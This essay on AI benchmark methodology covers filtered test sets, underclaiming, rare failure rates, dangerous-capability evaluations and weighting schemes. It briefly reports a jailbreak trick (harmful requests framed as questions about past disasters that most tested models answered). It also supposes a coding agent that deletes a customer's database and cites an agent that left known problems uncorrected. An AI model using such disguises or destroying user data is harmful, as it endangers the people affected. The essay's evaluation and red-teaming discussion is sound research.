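A failure rate can be misleading without the rule used to select the tasks. An appendix to *FailureScope* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet failed 77% of "frontier-hard" tasks and GPT-5.4-nano failed 87%. It also reports a failure rate of only 44% for the much older Llama 3 70B. Compared directly, these numbers would make Llama the best of the three, so the newer models almost certainly faced a harder selection of tasks.

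OpenAI uses a filtered test of this sort for safety. It explains in its GPT-5.4 documentation that it built its Production Benchmarks around conversations its existing models had handled poorly, and warns that the error rates are not representative of average traffic. OpenAI also acknowledges that the industry has used deliberately difficult prompts both to see how models behave under stress and to predict how often they will misbehave.

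To measure how common a weakness is, OpenAI now also uses natural conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams and colleagues (2026) replay past conversations with a new model in place of the old one. The share of the new model's replies that contain a given fault is a direct forecast of how common that fault will be after release. In a study of GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Outside researchers can do something similar with public collections of chats.

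Williams and colleagues describe the remaining difficulties as collecting a large enough sample and auditing it with a method sensitive enough to detect the fault. If an automatic checker detects only half of the cases, the estimated rate will be half the true one. After finding a weakness by search, researchers can use a filtered set of a few hundred known failures to build the checker and measure how many it misses. They can then run the checker on random conversations to learn how common the weakness is.

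Some weaknesses will hardly ever show up. If one economics question in 10,000 were about Fordism, raising a model's error rate on that topic from 6% to 32% would lower its average economics score by less than 0.01 percentage points.

### Bowman's warning about underclaiming

People often cite failures found by search, or failures of old models, as limits of AI in general. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) describes one case. In 2017, Jia and Liang altered the passages in a reading test in a way that fooled models but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the original test and 39 on one altered version. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 on that version, cutting the error by about half, yet papers kept citing the 2017 result as evidence about current systems.

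Careful analysis takes time. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. The median delay between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. At METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, AI models' time horizon would double ten times in three years.

A filtered test can mislead even when the model is new, because the model used to screen the examples can score zero by construction. Someone could do the same to a careful person by building a test entirely from items on which that person reasonably disagreed with the majority label. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". That is right for the screening model but a little too strong for later, unrelated models, since CLIP's 71% on ImageNet-A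 does show that it can recognise most of those images.

*FailureScope* describes a recent example of a limit that only some models have. The smaller open models failed every time on one group of word problems about people's ages, while GPT-5.4 and the Claude models failed between 0% and 20% of the time. A study that tested only the small models would have concluded that models could not solve these problems at all.

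Bowman worries mainly about the consequences of such claims. A company that sees a system working well has little reason to trust researchers who insist it understands nothing, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. Underclaiming also leaves governments and researchers less prepared for more capable systems. Bowman therefore asks anyone who reports a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one.

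### Rare failures that cost a lot

The reply to Bowman is that rare failures can do serious harm. Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's database once in 100,000 sessions, and people start a million sessions a day. About ten customers would lose their data each day, but a random sample of 1,000 sessions would have a 99% chance of containing no deletions. When a test finds no failures in n trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 sessions without a failure.

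How often a failure occurs in ordinary use is an even worse guide when someone is trying to cause it. AutoBencher also searches for harmful requests that models fail to refuse. Every model tested except Claude 3 answered some requests disguised as questions about past disasters, such as the 1977 collision of two airliners in Tenerife. Ordinary users would rarely phrase a request that way, but an attacker who learns of the trick can use it every time.

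Other rare failures do little harm. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) gives the example of models that recommend walking to a nearby car wash to get the car cleaned. Epoch AI suspects that such "gotchas" have limited practical relevance, because a model doing a longer task would be more likely to catch its own mistake. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* gives some reason to doubt this. Claude Sonnet 5's most common fault in that study was leaving a problem uncorrected although it was aware of it, which happened in 82 of the 100 tasks.

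Bowman's argument and the reply are compatible if reports of a failure include both how often it happens and how serious it is. A filtered set can help show how serious a failure is, because it supplies enough cases to see what happens after each one. The frequency has to come from a natural sample or, for deliberate attacks, from an estimate of how many people will try.

### Showing that a model can't do something dangerous

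Under their safety policies, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind often justify releasing a model partly by showing that it lacks certain dangerous abilities. A single success shows that a model has an ability, but failures are much harder to interpret.

A low score on a filtered benchmark is poor evidence that a model can't carry out a dangerous project, because the builder chose items that models fail. The items may also be harder than the project or unrelated to it. It is better evidence if the model fails tasks that anyone attempting the project would have to complete, or easier versions of them, even with good tools and many attempts. A model that fails 30 out of 30 such tasks could still have a true success rate of nearly 10%, and at 10%, an attacker who can try 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

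In early 2026 a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, argued that benchmarks hard enough for this purpose were running out. Claude Opus 4.6 could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks in METR's suite. It also saturated the tests that Anthropic had used to show that earlier models fell short of ASL-4, a higher danger level in its safety policy. Anthropic then relied on a survey of 16 of its researchers, who said the model could not fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company.

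New tests are possible but expensive. The METR researcher calculated that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. Models might also saturate the tasks before the tasks were finished. The researcher expected that if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous abilities in leading models.

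The alternatives have problems too. Researchers can measure how much a model helps people do a dangerous task, but such studies take months. Expert forecasters may not know the subject well enough, and outsiders may distrust a company's survey of its own staff. Independent auditors with access to company information would help, but such auditing has barely begun. The researcher also pointed out that relying on any of these methods means assuming the result will be reassuring, and at some point an accurate measurement will show that the model is dangerous. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, so a harder hacking test could no longer rule out that capability in that model.

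Epoch AI is more optimistic about building new tests. The old recipe, in its account, was a text-only task that is easy to grade, takes a few hours and is one that human experts do better than AI. Epoch AI recommends giving up at least one of these features:

- Tasks can include images. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked models which step of the manual first used each part. Top models scored around 40%.
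- Tasks can be much longer, such as a long run of card games or a large software project.
- Results can be hard to grade. Builders can use existing human judging, as when the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria as those of the contestants.
- Tasks can be beyond human experts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* uses unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check.

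It is still easy to underestimate how difficult a benchmark's tasks need to be. On its podcast, Epoch AI describes MirrorCode, in which a model must rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a working copy, without seeing the source code. The builders can make the task harder by choosing larger programs, up to tens of millions of lines, but models saturated many of the early tasks before the benchmark was released. At the time of the recording, models could rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines but not the hardest ones, which had roughly 100,000 lines.

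Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking, argues on the podcast that a benchmark is useful even if models saturate it on release, because we then know they can do those tasks. That is true for tracking progress, but a saturated test can't support a claim that a model is safe. Most of Epoch AI's proposals are meant to find things models still can't do, but a model that struggles with furniture parts might still be able to attack a power grid. The long software projects come closest to what a safety case needs, provided they resemble steps in a real attack.

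### One set of tasks for both purposes

A builder can find weaknesses and measure how common they are with the same benchmark by keeping some of the tasks that the screening model solved. In the 1,000-task example from "Why first scores are low and the next ones jump", the old model failed 275 tasks and solved 725. Suppose the builder keeps all 275 failures and a random tenth of the successes, or 73 tasks. Each of the 73 represents about ten tasks, so it counts ten times. The new model scores 61.3% on the first group and 94.5% on the second, which gives

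0.275 × 61.3% + 0.725 × 94.5% = 85.4%.

This is the new model's expected score on all 1,000 tasks, calculated from 348 of them. The weighting also removes regression to the mean. On a rerun, the old model would solve 39% of the tasks it had failed but only 85% of those it had solved. The weighted average is 72.5%, its score on the full set.

The standard error combines the errors of the two groups:

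√( 0.275² × 0.613 × 0.387 / 275 + 0.725² × 0.945 × 0.055 / 73 ) = 2.1 percentage points.

Nearly all of it comes from the 73 successes. One more wrong answer among them lowers the weighted score by 1 point, while one more among the 275 failures lowers it by 0.1 points.

A random sample of 348 tasks would be slightly more precise, but it would contain far fewer hard tasks. The builder can also compromise by keeping fewer failures and more successes:

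| | All 275 failures, 73 successes | 156 failures, 192 successes | Random 348 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the new model's score | 2.1 points | 1.6 points | 1.9 points |
| Hard tasks | 95 | 55 | 35 |
| Tasks the new model fails | 110 | 71 | 51 |

The split in the middle column gives the smallest standard error possible with 348 tasks. The builder samples each group in proportion to its size times √( s(1 − s) ), where s is the new model's score on that group. The builder won't know these scores in advance, but a rough guess is good enough. This split gives a more precise estimate than a random sample and a larger share of hard tasks. Keeping every failure makes sense when the main purpose is to study failures.

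The same weights can be used to estimate how common a weakness is. Suppose the new model misreads dates in 11 of the 275 old failures and in one of the 73 old successes. The old success counts ten times, so the estimate for the full set is 11 + 10 = 21 tasks, or 2.1%. The standard error is about one percentage point, almost entirely because of that one heavily weighted case. A builder who needs a more precise rate can run the model on more of the old successes.

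This design is weak at finding faults that the old model didn't have. If a new fault affects 2% of the 725 tasks that the old model solved, only one or two of the affected tasks will be in the benchmark. Builders should therefore draw some new random tasks for each generation of models.

### What the builder has to record

Nobody can calculate the weights afterwards unless the builder keeps these records:

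- Every rejected item, with its files and answer key. If the builder can't store or share them all, a random sample and an exact count of the rest are enough.
- The screening models, including their versions, prompts, tools and settings. Other researchers need these to repeat the screening and to recognise related models that may also be at a disadvantage.
- The number of attempts and the result of each one. An item that a model solves in two of five attempts is a failure under one rule and a success under another. With the individual results, the builder can put such items in a middle group with its own weight.
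- The chance that each item had of being kept, since its weight is one divided by that chance.

Human reviewers also need to check the failures and the successes by the same standard. If they look for wrong answer keys only among the failures, faulty items among the successes stay in, and each counts ten times in the weighted score. Builders who rewrite items to make them harder should keep the originals for that score.

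Weighting can only recover the average score on the items the builder started with. Contributors wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam to be difficult for models, so even with every rejected question and a complete log, the weighted score would be an average over difficult exam questions. A forecaster would still need a separate sample of what academics do at work.
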